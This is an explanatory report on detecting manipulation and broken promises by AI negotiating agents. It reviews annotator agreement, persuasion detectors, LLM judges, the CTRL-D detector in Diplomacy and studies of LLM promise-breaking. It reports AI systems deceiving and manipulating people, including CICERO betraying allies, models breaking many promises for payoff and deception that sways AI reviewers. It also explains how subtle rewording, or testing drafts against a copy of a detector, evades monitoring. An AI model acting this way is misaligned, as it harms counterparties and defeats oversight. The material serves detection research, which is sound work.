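Suppose two people each read 100 of the dealer's messages and flag 20 as manipulative.

| | Second person flags | Second person doesn't flag | Total |
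|---|---|---|---|
| First person flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First person doesn't flag | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 messages, but if each had flagged 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement.

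People rarely do much better than that when they label manipulation. Annotators for *MentalManip* (2024) reached 0.596 on a version of kappa for more than two people, and the researchers called the judgement very subjective. Annotators for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached 0.429.

The DISARM team (Smith, Eslami and colleagues) had the same difficulty when it tried to build a detector that used only the text. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the manipulating agent's replies, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. The kappas between an LLM classifier and the researchers ranged from 0.010 to 0.106. In the example above, a classifier that flagged 20 messages and had a kappa of 0.06 would share about 5 flags with the first person, compared with 4 by chance. The team abandoned the classifier and describes reliable detection from text alone as an open problem.

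Kappa can be misleading when nearly all messages belong to one category. If two people each flag two of 100 messages, with none in common, they agree on 96 messages but have a kappa slightly below zero. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, measured agreement on "emotional blackmail" with two chance-corrected statistics. One gave 0.24, and the other, which is less sensitive to this problem, gave 0.76. Kappas from different collections are therefore only roughly comparable.

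### Overt and subtle persuasion

Some ways a dealer's agent can phrase its sales talk are much easier to detect than others. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, using a benchmark called Persuaficial. They took human-written passages from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and an online debating forum. People had labelled half of these passages as persuasive, and four LLMs rewrote that half. Some rewrites kept the same level of persuasion, some strengthened it, and some made it "more subtle and harder to detect". In a fourth version, the LLM saw only a factual summary and wrote its own persuasive text. The same four LLMs also served as detectors, with no worked examples.

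The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). These are the scores for the news passages.

| Detector | Human-written | AI, subtle | AI, strengthened | AI, from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

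Persuasion that an AI wrote from a summary was easier to detect than human persuasion, but persuasion that an AI rewrote to be subtle was harder to detect. Subtle rewriting lowered F1 by an average of 20% across the three English sources. Simple paraphrasing made almost no difference, so AI authorship alone doesn't make persuasion harder to detect. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

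The non-persuasive passages stayed the same, so the drop comes from missed persuasive passages. Judging from the scores, GPT-4.1 Mini caught six or seven in ten persuasive news passages written by people, but only about three in ten after subtle rewriting.

Gemma and Gemini seem to do better, but they may just have flagged more passages, persuasive or not. Half the passages were persuasive, so a detector that flagged every passage would have an F1 of 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall). No detector beat that score on subtle text from any of the three English sources. On posts from the debating forum, Gemini's F1 stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 however the text was written, as it would if the model flagged nearly every post.

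Subtle texts used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements rather than exclamations or rhetorical questions. Overt texts used more comparatives and superlatives, and those written from a summary contained more commands. A detector would probably flag "Don't miss the best van on the market!" but could easily miss "You might want to bear in mind that vans like this tend to sell quickly in spring."

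The benchmark also measures persuasion, which is broader than manipulation. The dealer's message about the new gearbox, with the invoice attached, is honest, but a perfect persuasion detector would flag it because it is persuasive.

### Cautious and sensitive detectors

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested detection of manipulation more directly, using LLMs to simulate both users and AI assistants. The benign assistants supported the user's goals. The malicious ones had instructions to guide users to a decision that contradicted their goals and was bad for both them and society. The conversations covered eight types of decision, from choosing lunch to moving abroad for a job. Each type had 999 conversations, 184 of them with a malicious assistant.

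The detector used an LLM, which first summarised what each speaker seemed to be trying to achieve. It then read the summaries together with the conversation and judged whether manipulation had occurred. In one version it answered yes or no, and in the other it gave a score from 0 to 10, with 2 as the threshold for an alarm.

| Decision | Precision, yes/no | Recall, yes/no | Precision, score | Recall, score |
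|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choices | 100% | 21% | 96% | 86% |
| Travel | 94% | 25% | 97% | 84% |
| Technology and privacy | 100% | 29% | 100% | 75% |
| Social relationships | 90% | 19% | 89% | 81% |
| Career | 92% | 18% | 90% | 76% |
| Ethical dilemma | 97% | 33% | 72% | 85% |
| Finance | 99% | 52% | 95% | 83% |
| Major life decisions | 94% | 19% | 90% | 70% |

When asked for a yes/no answer, the LLM missed 73% of the malicious assistants and raised 15 false alarms across about 6,500 benign conversations. When asked for a score, it missed 20% and raised 129 false alarms. An LLM that answers "no" may therefore still have detected signs of manipulation, which asking for a score can reveal.

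These precision figures depend on a base rate of 18%. If only 5% of conversations were manipulative and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 86% for the yes/no version and 68% for the score. At a base rate of 1%, the figures would be 54% and 29%. Both versions would still do much better than the detector in the first section's example, so the results are encouraging, though limited.

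The detector may work less well in practice than these results suggest. Pi and colleagues chose the threshold of 2 because it performed best, and a threshold picked this way often does worse on new conversations. Many of the malicious assistants were also clumsy. Without time to plan, they tended to contradict the user's stated goal directly, and simulated users accepted their advice in only 2% of short conversations. When the researchers had them plan a strategy first, acceptance rose to 15% and the detector gave them lower manipulation scores, so the more effective manipulators were harder to detect. In conversations with one more exchange, planning raised acceptance from 6% to 36%.

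In bargaining, a detector that reacts to conflicting intentions could flag every competent negotiator. An assistant that works against the user's goals is suspicious, but a counterparty is supposed to have different goals. Even an honest dealer wants a high price while the bakery wants a low one.

The two-step method comes from *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024), where it raised recall by 13.6% and false positives by 14.6% compared with a simple prompt. The researchers accepted the extra false alarms because they thought missing a case was far worse when someone's mental health was at risk. The right balance for the bakery depends on what it does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the bakery only asks for an invoice, but the bakery could lose a good van if it walks away.

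### How well a human check validates an AI judge

Clearer rules might help a detector. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for 15 manipulation strategies and uses them to compare 13 LLMs. Each model held four-turn conversations with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each strategy.

The rules are more concrete than most definitions of tactics. "Obfuscation", for instance, includes avoiding a clear answer for two or more turns after the user asks for a judgement about a risk. "Fabrication" applies when a model states specific facts or figures without solid evidence for them in its private reasoning.

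The judge could apply the second rule because it had the reasoning each model wrote before its reply, whereas the bakery would see only the reply. The judge's instructions also pushed it towards finding manipulation. They described even one extra sentence of empathy as possible manipulation and included a warning not to "give 0 lightly" if the model had planned a strategy and used it.

To validate the judge, Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each one. Some annotators gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120 out of a possible 150, while most of the judge's totals fell between 20 and 40. The researchers therefore rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread. After rescaling, the correlation between the judge's totals and the human ones was 0.459.

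Yue and colleagues take this as support for the judge's reliability. The correlation is far too strong to be chance, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The correlation also concerns total scores, so a judge could rank conversations roughly as people do and still mislabel a particular sentence. Rescaling also removes any evidence about whether the judge finds too much manipulation overall, which the bakery would need to know before trusting an alarm.

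Another of the study's results suggests that the judge sometimes overcounted manipulation. When the researchers told one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for fabrication and emotional blackmail fell, but its scores for obfuscation and for hiding an aim behind apparent neutrality rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increases may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation.

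Akbulut and colleagues were more cautious, limiting their tactic counts to public policy because they had checked their judge on that subject, using 5,401 human annotations of 499 replies. By the same standard, a detector tested on life advice would need a new check before the bakery used it in negotiations with van dealers.

### Why detectors fail

Many categories of manipulation are vague. In ChatbotManip, three people labelled each of 100 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 for peer pressure but only 0.23 for guilt-tripping. "Gaslighting" usually means making people doubt their own memory or perception. Annotators found it in 56% of conversations in which the chatbot was told only to be persuasive, but on one of the two measures, agreement on it was the lowest of any tactic. Some annotators may have used the word for any slippery argument. The annotators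 for SELF-PERCEPT had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. An innocent person might also accuse someone, deny something or seem to be feigning innocence.

Before classifying users' replies to the agent, three members of the DISARM team drafted definitions, revised them after discussing their disagreements over 30 conversations, and then labelled 20 more independently. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.82. This suggests that working through disagreements is a worthwhile way to make definitions less vague, although users' replies may be easier to classify than an agent's tactics.

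The text often lacks context too, as with the dealer's rival buyer. Pi and colleagues' yes/no detector did best on financial decisions. They suggest this is because misleading investment claims and pressure are more explicit than manipulation between friends. However, a reader of the transcript would see no sign that a plausible claim was false.

Some tactics also spread over many turns. The planned manipulators in Pi and colleagues' simulations often began by agreeing with the user, then stressed the risks of the user's choice, and only later introduced their own choice. Yue and colleagues' judge found a similar progression, with obfuscation early, fabricated claims and false authority in the middle, and emotional pressure towards the end. For example, a dealer's agent could ask a bakery on Monday what it would do if its old van broke down, then mention on Thursday how many breakdowns the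 agent has seen this month. Neither message is suspicious alone, so a detector that labels one message at a time would probably miss the connection.

Finally, honest sellers use many of the same techniques as manipulative ones. Contro and colleagues' annotators called 84% of conversations manipulative when the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75% when it was told only to persuade, and 10% when it was supposed to be helpful. The 75% figure may show that LLMs manipulate when told to persuade, as the researchers conclude, or that people call strong persuasion manipulative. Either way, a detector trained on such labels will have difficulty telling a hard sell from a dishonest one. Pi and colleagues' score-based detector had its lowest precision, 72%, when the topic was whether to report unethical behaviour at work. An honest adviser would have to mention the risk of retaliation, which a manipulator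 might also use to frighten the user.

### Closer to real negotiations

Most of these tests used simulated conversations in which one side gave advice. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) is among the closest to bargaining. It uses messages from a board game in which players make alliances and often betray them. Three of its researchers labelled 128 messages for eight tactics, and several LLMs labelled the same messages. The LLMs agreed well with the researchers on socially simple tactics such as compliments and apologies. The prompt affected the results more than the model's size did, so a poor result from one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

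However, these labels describe only rhetoric. A compliment is easy to recognise, but a player who gives one may be a loyal ally or about to attack.

In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandao chose a narrower question that suits a sales chat: whether the customer had asked for a product recommendation. They generated 630 conversations with an LLM, varying the customer's age group, the product and the sales tactic, and tested both trained classifiers and prompted LLMs. This question is a better target for a detector than "was this manipulative?" because its answer is clear from the transcript. But the bakery asked to hear about vans, so a dealer could mislead it without making an unsolicited recommendation.

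Neither test shows how a detector would perform on commercial negotiations, where both sides bluff and some bluffs are acceptable. To find out, researchers would need transcripts with records of what each side knew, so they could check claims against facts instead of relying on annotators' impressions.

### Weaker detectors and stronger manipulators

The dealer may have a better AI than the bakery, but a cheap detector might still be good enough if recognising a tactic is easier than using it well.

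*SCI-Defense* (2026) tests whether a language model can detect persuasive text that people add to web pages so that AI search engines will rank them higher. GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored texts for persuasion. It scored a manipulative text higher than an honest one 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a stronger model, and the two models made the same decision on 98.9% of texts. When attackers shortened their text to a normal length, the manipulative text scored higher between 82% and 96% of the time. Short, weak persuasion was hard to catch if the detector could wrongly flag only 1% of honest texts, though the shortened attacks also lost most of their effect.

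A cheap detector may therefore be adequate when the manipulation is blatant. Persuaficial suggests that it could become inadequate if the manipulator tries to avoid detection, since one sentence of instructions was enough to make text much harder to flag. A capable agent could also test drafts on its own copy of a common detector and send only those that the detector did not flag.

CogManip also used a weaker model to judge stronger ones. GPT-4o is older and less capable than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it could use the stronger models' private reasoning when judging them. The four models with the highest manipulation scores were among the five with the highest general ratings, which suggests that manipulative ability may grow with general ability. The other model in that five, GPT-5.4, had a lower manipulation score.

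Being able to spot manipulation is also different from resisting it. In one review setting that Smith, Guo and colleagues tested, the reviewers had to decide on a request and were not asked to look for deception. Deception by Claude Opus 4.6 raised approvals by 11 percentage points when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 79 points when it was Gemma 4 31B.

None of these studies was a direct test, which would vary the ability of the detector and the manipulator separately, include honest agents of equal ability, and let the manipulator adapt to the detector.

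### Would better models solve the problem?

Several of the detectors in these tests (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are one or two generations old and much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A new detector would probably do better, but how much better depends on why the old ones failed.

Researchers can separate an AI's lack of skill from disagreement over definitions by comparing how well people agree with each other and how well the AI agrees with them.

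| What they labelled | Kappa between people | Kappa between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative tactics, in the DISARM pilot | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| How far an AI revised a claim after a user disagreed, in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Whether a reply broke one specified rule, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In the DISARM pilot, the AI did far worse than the people. A better model or prompt could plausibly close much of that gap. But the two researchers often disagreed, and a detector can't match both when their labels differ.

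In the study of revised claims, the AI judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did, so a more capable one would have had little room to improve. Simplifying the categories helped more. When the researchers asked only whether the AI being judged had kept or dropped its claim, agreement between the AI judge and people rose from 0.52 to 0.67. EUDAIMONIA's annotators judged each reply against a single specified rule, and both people and the AI judge were fairly consistent.

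*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated judge on subjective questions. That seems right for whether a message is a guilt trip or an honest expression of disappointment. It doesn't hold for questions with a factual answer. People are poor at spotting lies, and a model could in principle predict better than any of them whether a gearbox is new. Researchers would have to compare the model's answers with the truth, because measuring its agreement with people who are often wrong would understate its ability.

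Even a perfect reader would lack facts that aren't in the text, such as whether the rival buyer exists. But a better model could detect that the dealer described the rival differently on Monday and Thursday, or made the claim just after the bakery hesitated.

For now, it makes sense to ask the detector narrower questions than "is this manipulation?" The bakery could ask it to list each factual claim that affects the price, mark those the dealer has given no evidence for, and point out any that changed during the talks. Two people could probably agree on most of those answers, and the bakery can use each item on the list to decide what to ask for next.

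## Tests that compare a promise with what the other side would gain

The bakery can check a claim about the gearbox by asking for the invoice. A promise is harder to check because there is nothing to inspect yet, but the bakery can consider whether the dealer, once paid, would gain more by keeping the promise or by breaking it. Researchers have tested this approach mainly in a board game, because a computer that plays the game well can estimate what each player would gain.

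### Diplomacy and a record of its lies

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players talk in private, two at a time. They then write orders for their armies and fleets, and everyone reveals them at once. The game uses no dice, and the side with more units wins any disputed territory, so a player can't get far without support from another player's units. The rules don't oblige anyone to give the support they promised.

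In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded 12 games containing 17,289 messages. Players had to mark each message as true or as a lie before sending it, and the receiver then marked whether they believed it. The labels record what the sender intended at the time, which an outsider reading the messages could only guess. Messages that mixed truth with lies counted as lies, and about 5% of all messages were labelled as lies. The average player had played more than fifty games before, and whoever told the most successful lies in a game earned a $10 bonus.

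Receivers caught only 42 of 207 lies, a recall of 20%, in the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing. When they suspected a message, they were right 25% of the time. (The paper also states that people spot 93.9% of lies, but this is inconsistent with its own counts.) Bond and DePaulo's judges caught a larger share of lies but also doubted many true statements. The Diplomacy players doubted very few messages of either kind, even though they had chosen to play a game that involves betrayal.

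A program that used the words, the earlier conversation and the two players' scores caught 38 of the same 207 lies. Both the players and the program missed 137 of the lies. The players did better on lies that a third player could contradict, because they could ask other players. The bakery could do the same by phoning another of the dealer's customers.

Skilled players rarely lie. An expert quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that each lie makes the other player less trusting in future, so lies work only if used sparingly. In one of the recorded games, the player controlling Italy won over England with several small truths and one large lie. A record of kept promises is therefore weak reassurance if the next promise is the first one worth breaking, whereas comparing a promise with what the other side would gain doesn't depend on that record.

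### How CTRL-D works

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL-D, a detector that combines the wording of a message with estimates of what each side would gain if the sender kept or broke the promise in it.

The estimates come from CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy. CICERO dominated human players over 40 games in an online league in 2022, according to Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found it less deceptive and less persuasive than people, so its success probably came mostly from strategy. CTRL-D uses the part of CICERO's strategic system called the value function, which takes the board position and the players' possible moves and returns a number for how well a player can expect to do.

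CTRL-D first turns the message into a proposed pair of actions, one for each player. In an example from the paper, Austria tells its ally Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks for support there. The proposed actions are for Italy to support the Austrian army in Serbia and for Austria to hold its position.

The next step is to consider what each player might do instead. Without the message, Italy would have attacked Vienna. Austria could break its word and attack Trieste, where Italy has a unit.

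From the values of these combinations, CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Here i is the player who receives the message and j is the player who sent it. The sender asks the receiver to take action â_i and promises to take action â_j in return. The receiver would otherwise have taken action a_i, and the sender might take action a_j instead of keeping the promise. If the receiver does x and the sender does y, u_i(x, y) is the estimated value to the receiver and u_j(x, y) is the value to the sender.

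Bait is what the receiver gains by going along with the request if the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the receiver loses by going along if the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what the sender gains from the receiver going along if the sender breaks the promise.

By CICERO's estimates, Italy would gain about 0.054 by helping an honest Austria (the bait) but lose 0.102, nearly twice as much, if Austria betrayed it (the switch). Italy's help would be slightly useful to a treacherous Austria, which would gain 0.011 (the edge). Austria's message was in fact a trick to get into Trieste.

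Finally, BERT, a small and fairly old language model, converts the message into a list of numbers. CTRL-D adds bait, switch and edge to the list and feeds it to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the message is deceptive. The researchers trained this network on about 1,850 messages from the 2020 games.

### The same calculation for a contract

Suppose a flour mill's AI agent asks a bakery to pay for a year's flour in advance instead of monthly, and promises priority delivery in return. The mill could take the money and still deliver at the standard speed. The values below are invented.

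| What happens | Value to the bakery | Value to the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery prepays, mill gives priority | 100 | not used |
| Bakery pays monthly, mill gives priority | 80 | not used |
| Bakery prepays, mill delivers at standard speed | 40 | 90 |
| Bakery pays monthly, mill delivers at standard speed | not used | 60 |

- Bait is 100 − 80 = 20, the bakery's gain from prepaying if the mill keeps its promise.
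- Switch is 100 − 40 = 60, the bakery's loss if it prepays and the mill doesn't deliver faster.
- Edge is 90 − 60 = 30, the extra value of prepayment to a mill that was never going to give priority.

Bait, switch and edge are all positive, as they were for Austria's message. But an honest offer could produce the same numbers, because none of the formulas uses the mill's value in the top row, where the mill receives the prepayment and keeps its promise. If that value is 70, the mill gains 20 by breaking the promise. If it is 95, perhaps because the mill hopes to sell to the bakery again next year, the mill loses 5 by breaking the promise.

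*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a formula for the "deception incentive", which is the most a party could get if everyone else did as they had announced, minus what it would get by keeping its own promise. For the mill, the incentive is 20 in the first case and zero in the second, where keeping the promise is its best option. CTRL-D may capture some of this indirectly, if the alternative move it considers is one the sender would prefer. A buyer working by hand should calculate the incentive separately.

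The bakery can also use the numbers to choose terms that protect it, without having to work out whether the agent was lying. Suppose it asks for a partial refund whenever a prepaid delivery arrives late. The refund raises the bakery's value for "prepay, standard" from 40 to 75 and lowers the mill's from 90 to 55. Switch falls from 60 to 25 and edge from 30 to −5. A mill that values the honest deal at 70 would now lose 15 by breaking its promise.

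### How well CTRL-D detected lies

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from the 2020 games, including 80 lies. For comparison, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to judge the same messages. They also gave Llama the board position and the orders that CICERO expected the sender to give.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
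| Llama, asked whether the sender was being deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, asked to compare the message with the expected orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama, given bait, switch and edge | 8.1% | 57.5% |
| The players themselves (on the 2020 test games) | 25.2% | 20.3% |

CTRL-D raised 20 alarms, and 19 were correct. With so few alarms, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 75% to almost 100%. It wrongly flagged only one of 920 true messages, and a detector needs a false-alarm rate about that low when lies are rare. Flagging so few messages also meant that it missed 61 of the 80 lies.

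When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 true ones. Its precision was barely better than the 8% or so expected from flagging messages at random, since about 8% of the messages were lies. It often treated a difference between the promised orders and CICERO's predicted orders as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. Giving it bait, switch and edge made it wrongly flag even more true messages.

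This comparison somewhat favours CTRL-D, because the researchers trained it on labelled messages from the same collection, whereas Llama had only written instructions. The test messages also seem to have come from the same games as the training messages, so the network could have learned the habits of particular players. Peskov and colleagues tested their program on whole games it had not seen, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some players played in more than one game.

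It is also unclear how much the estimates of gain contributed. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used the three quantities without the text, and detection was poor. Flagging a message when each quantity passed a threshold gave 14.0% precision and 42.9% recall, and a weighted sum gave 25.0% precision and 21.4% recall. The paper reports no results for the same network on the text alone, which would be the obvious next test. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, raised recall to 41.3% and lowered precision to 76.7%, so the text evidently matters a lot.

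*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on the 2020 games, which is the closest thing to a version without estimates of gain. The detector uses the text plus simple facts about the game, such as the season and the difference in score. The paper reports a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for true messages) of 0.60, while the counts for CTRL-D imply about 0.67. This is weak evidence that estimating the gains helps, because the two teams used different test messages and networks.

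Wongkamjan and colleagues then tried CTRL-D on messages from a much larger collection of 40,000 online games played by people and CICERO. Nobody had labelled the lies in those games, so reviewers compared the promises in the messages CTRL-D flagged with the orders the senders later gave. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and 72.7% of its flags were correct. Llama flagged 6.6% when it compared messages with expected orders, and 28.2% of its flags were correct.

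The drop from 95.0% to 72.7% may be partly due to how the reviewers worked. They could recognise a lie only if the sender's orders contradicted the message, which also happens when a sender changes their mind. They checked only flagged messages, so recall on this collection is unknown. If 5% of the messages were lies, as in the 2020 games, CTRL-D caught about one in five of them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues hope such alarms will make players stop and think before agreeing, but they have not yet tested this during a game.

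### The lies it missed

Of the 61 missed lies in the first test, 41 contained no proposal that CTRL-D could turn into a pair of actions. In an earlier version of the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues report that they classed all 41 as something other than a deceptive move. Their other categories include false excuses and pretended friendship. For instance, one player lied by writing "Let's be friend!", but the message contains no move for CICERO to evaluate.

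In the other 20 cases, the program had misread the proposal. The researchers corrected these readings by hand and ran the detector again. Recall rose from 23.8% to 30.0%, as CTRL-D caught five more of the lies but still missed the other 15. Translating messages into actions more accurately would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. On messages that explicitly proposed moves, recall was 41.3% and precision was 86.8%.

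The first test produced one false alarm. Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy elsewhere. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. CTRL-D measures how tempting it is to break a promise, so it can wrongly flag promises that people keep.

A sales negotiation probably contains fewer lies that the method can test. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies in the 2020 games by keyword, and 286 of 842 involved moves. The van dealer's lie about a rival buyer would not fall into that group, because "someone else has offered €18,500" is a claim about the present, not a promise.

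### Promises made by AI systems

People told all the lies in the first test. The larger collection included messages from CICERO, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them. So there is little direct evidence on how well CTRL-D detects lies by an AI. There is better evidence that AI systems break promises, and some evidence about when they do.

CICERO is an example. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which it broke promises anyway. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to trick England, convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. An AI that makes a new plan every turn may also break a promise that matched its plan at the time, which would harm a counterparty just as much.

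Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured how often general-purpose LLMs break promises in the same game. Four models each played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in their messages, and another compared each promise with the next set of orders. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. (This is a share of promises, so it isn't comparable with the 5% of all messages that people marked as lies.)

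How often the models broke their promises depended heavily on what they had promised. The four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises when they give up little by doing so. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because the models often had trouble writing valid support orders. The measurements are also rough. When three GPT-4o judges labelled 50 messages, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.5, even though they were the same model with different randomness settings.

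The type of promise could still serve as a crude substitute for a value function. If the mill promises to put the bakery first during a shortage, keeping that promise may mean turning away another customer. The bakery should probably want more protection for that promise than for one the mill would lose almost nothing by keeping.

Shi and colleagues studied promises in simpler games where the payoffs were known exactly. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so anyone who orders the expensive dish shifts part of its cost onto the others. Each model received all the players' announcements, including its own, and then chose its action in private. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with only two possible actions, when a model could gain by breaking its promise, it did so more than 70% of the time.

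A positive deception incentive is therefore a useful warning sign with such models, though a model that could gain by breaking its word sometimes kept it. The experiment made betrayal unusually easy, because each game lasted one round and a broken promise carried no penalty beyond its effect on the payoffs. The researchers also wrote the announcements, and a model might treat a promise it wrote itself differently.

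In most cases, the models did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like pursuing payoffs without reflection than deliberate deception. If so, the bakery might spot an unreliable promise by estimating the payoffs, even when the mill's reasoning logs contain no plan to deceive. The bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit may be a similar case.

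A broken promise doesn't prove that the sender lied, since a delivery can fail because a lorry broke down. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) distinguished lies from accidents with a game that sometimes reversed an agent's chosen move at random. Some agents that pledged to cooperate had planned to betray, while others meant to cooperate but had their move reversed.

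A classifier that read only the pledges told these apart with an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one type above a random case of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used details of the situation from the agents' prompts scored 0.76. This fits the idea that circumstances reveal more than wording does, but only 25 of the 1,261 pledges were sincere ones that the game had reversed, so the difference could be due to chance.

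### From the board to a contract

Llama 3.1 8B was already a small model when the researchers tested it, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. A current model would probably follow the position on the board better and might raise far fewer false alarms, but it would not necessarily detect lies from wording alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested testing their method next on Avalon, a game in which some players hide their roles. In *Looking Into The Past* (2026), an LLM judged whether each of 480 Avalon messages was deceptive. Half were, and the LLM was right between 51% and 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. The original prompt explained who had reasons to lie but included no estimate of what a player would gain from a particular lie.

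The bigger obstacle is that contracts have no equivalent of CICERO, whose value function works because Diplomacy has fixed rules, a visible board and a clear way to win. No program has played through thousands of flour deals and learned to estimate what a year's prepayment is worth to this mill.

The bakery can still do part of the calculation. Bait and switch use only the bakery's own values, which it can estimate from what a late delivery costs and what it would earn by keeping the cash. Edge and the deception incentive depend on the mill's values, so the bakery has to use ranges for those. If the mill's value for keeping the promise could be anywhere from 70 to 95, its gain from breaking the promise could range from 20 down to nothing. The possibility of a gain as high as 20 justifies asking for the refund clause, though the range is too wide to support accusing the mill.

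False facts can make even the bakery's own valuations wrong. In Diplomacy, both players see the same board, but a seller usually knows things the buyer doesn't. Suppose the bakery values "prepay, priority" at 100 because the mill's agent falsely said that flour prices will jump in spring. If the true value is 70, the bakery would be better off paying monthly, which is worth 80. The bakery calculates Bait as 20, but it is really −10. The mill could then keep its promise in full and still have manipulated the bakery into a bad deal. To guard against this, the bakery would have to base its valuations on sources other than the mill.

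An agent that knew about such a detector could adapt to it, for instance by promising less so that a deceptive offer looked ordinary. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs may help future systems hide deception.

Later research provides some of what a version for trade would need. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, exchange resources in simulated markets. The researchers set how much each agent valued each resource, so they could calculate what every offer was worth to both sides. They call a counteroffer "extractive" if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. A program could flag such offers. But the exchange happened as soon as an agent accepted, so the agents had no promises about later conduct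 to break.

An LLM could probably do the calculation if someone supplied the values. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents represented it accurately and early in their reasoning. They often failed to use it to get better deals, but a detector wouldn't need to bargain. It would still need to know the preferences, which a real counterparty has good reasons to keep private.

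The bakery should keep its table of values from the mill's agent for the same reasons. When Erdogan and colleagues gave agents each other's exact values instead of just a ranking, several models made more extractive counteroffers. With GPT-6 Sol on both sides, the total gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the possible maximum. Erdogan and colleagues also describe an alternative where both sides give exact values to a mediator, who uses them without passing them on. A detector run by such a mediator could calculate edge as well as bait and switch, if both sides reported their values truthfully.

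## Experiments in which AI agents negotiate with each other

If the bakery's own AI agent negotiates with the dealer's, the owner may not read any of the exchange until the two agents have agreed. The bakery's agent then has to notice any manipulation, or at least withstand it. These are separate abilities, and experiments with pairs of AI agents have mostly measured the ability to withstand manipulation.

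### Arranging a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues had pairs of AI agents negotiate a meeting time, with one agent trying to influence the other and up to 12 turns to agree. Six models played the influencing agent and three played its target. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no deal. Agents told to negotiate fairly won their preferred slot in only 2.7% of runs, but other instructions produced very different results.

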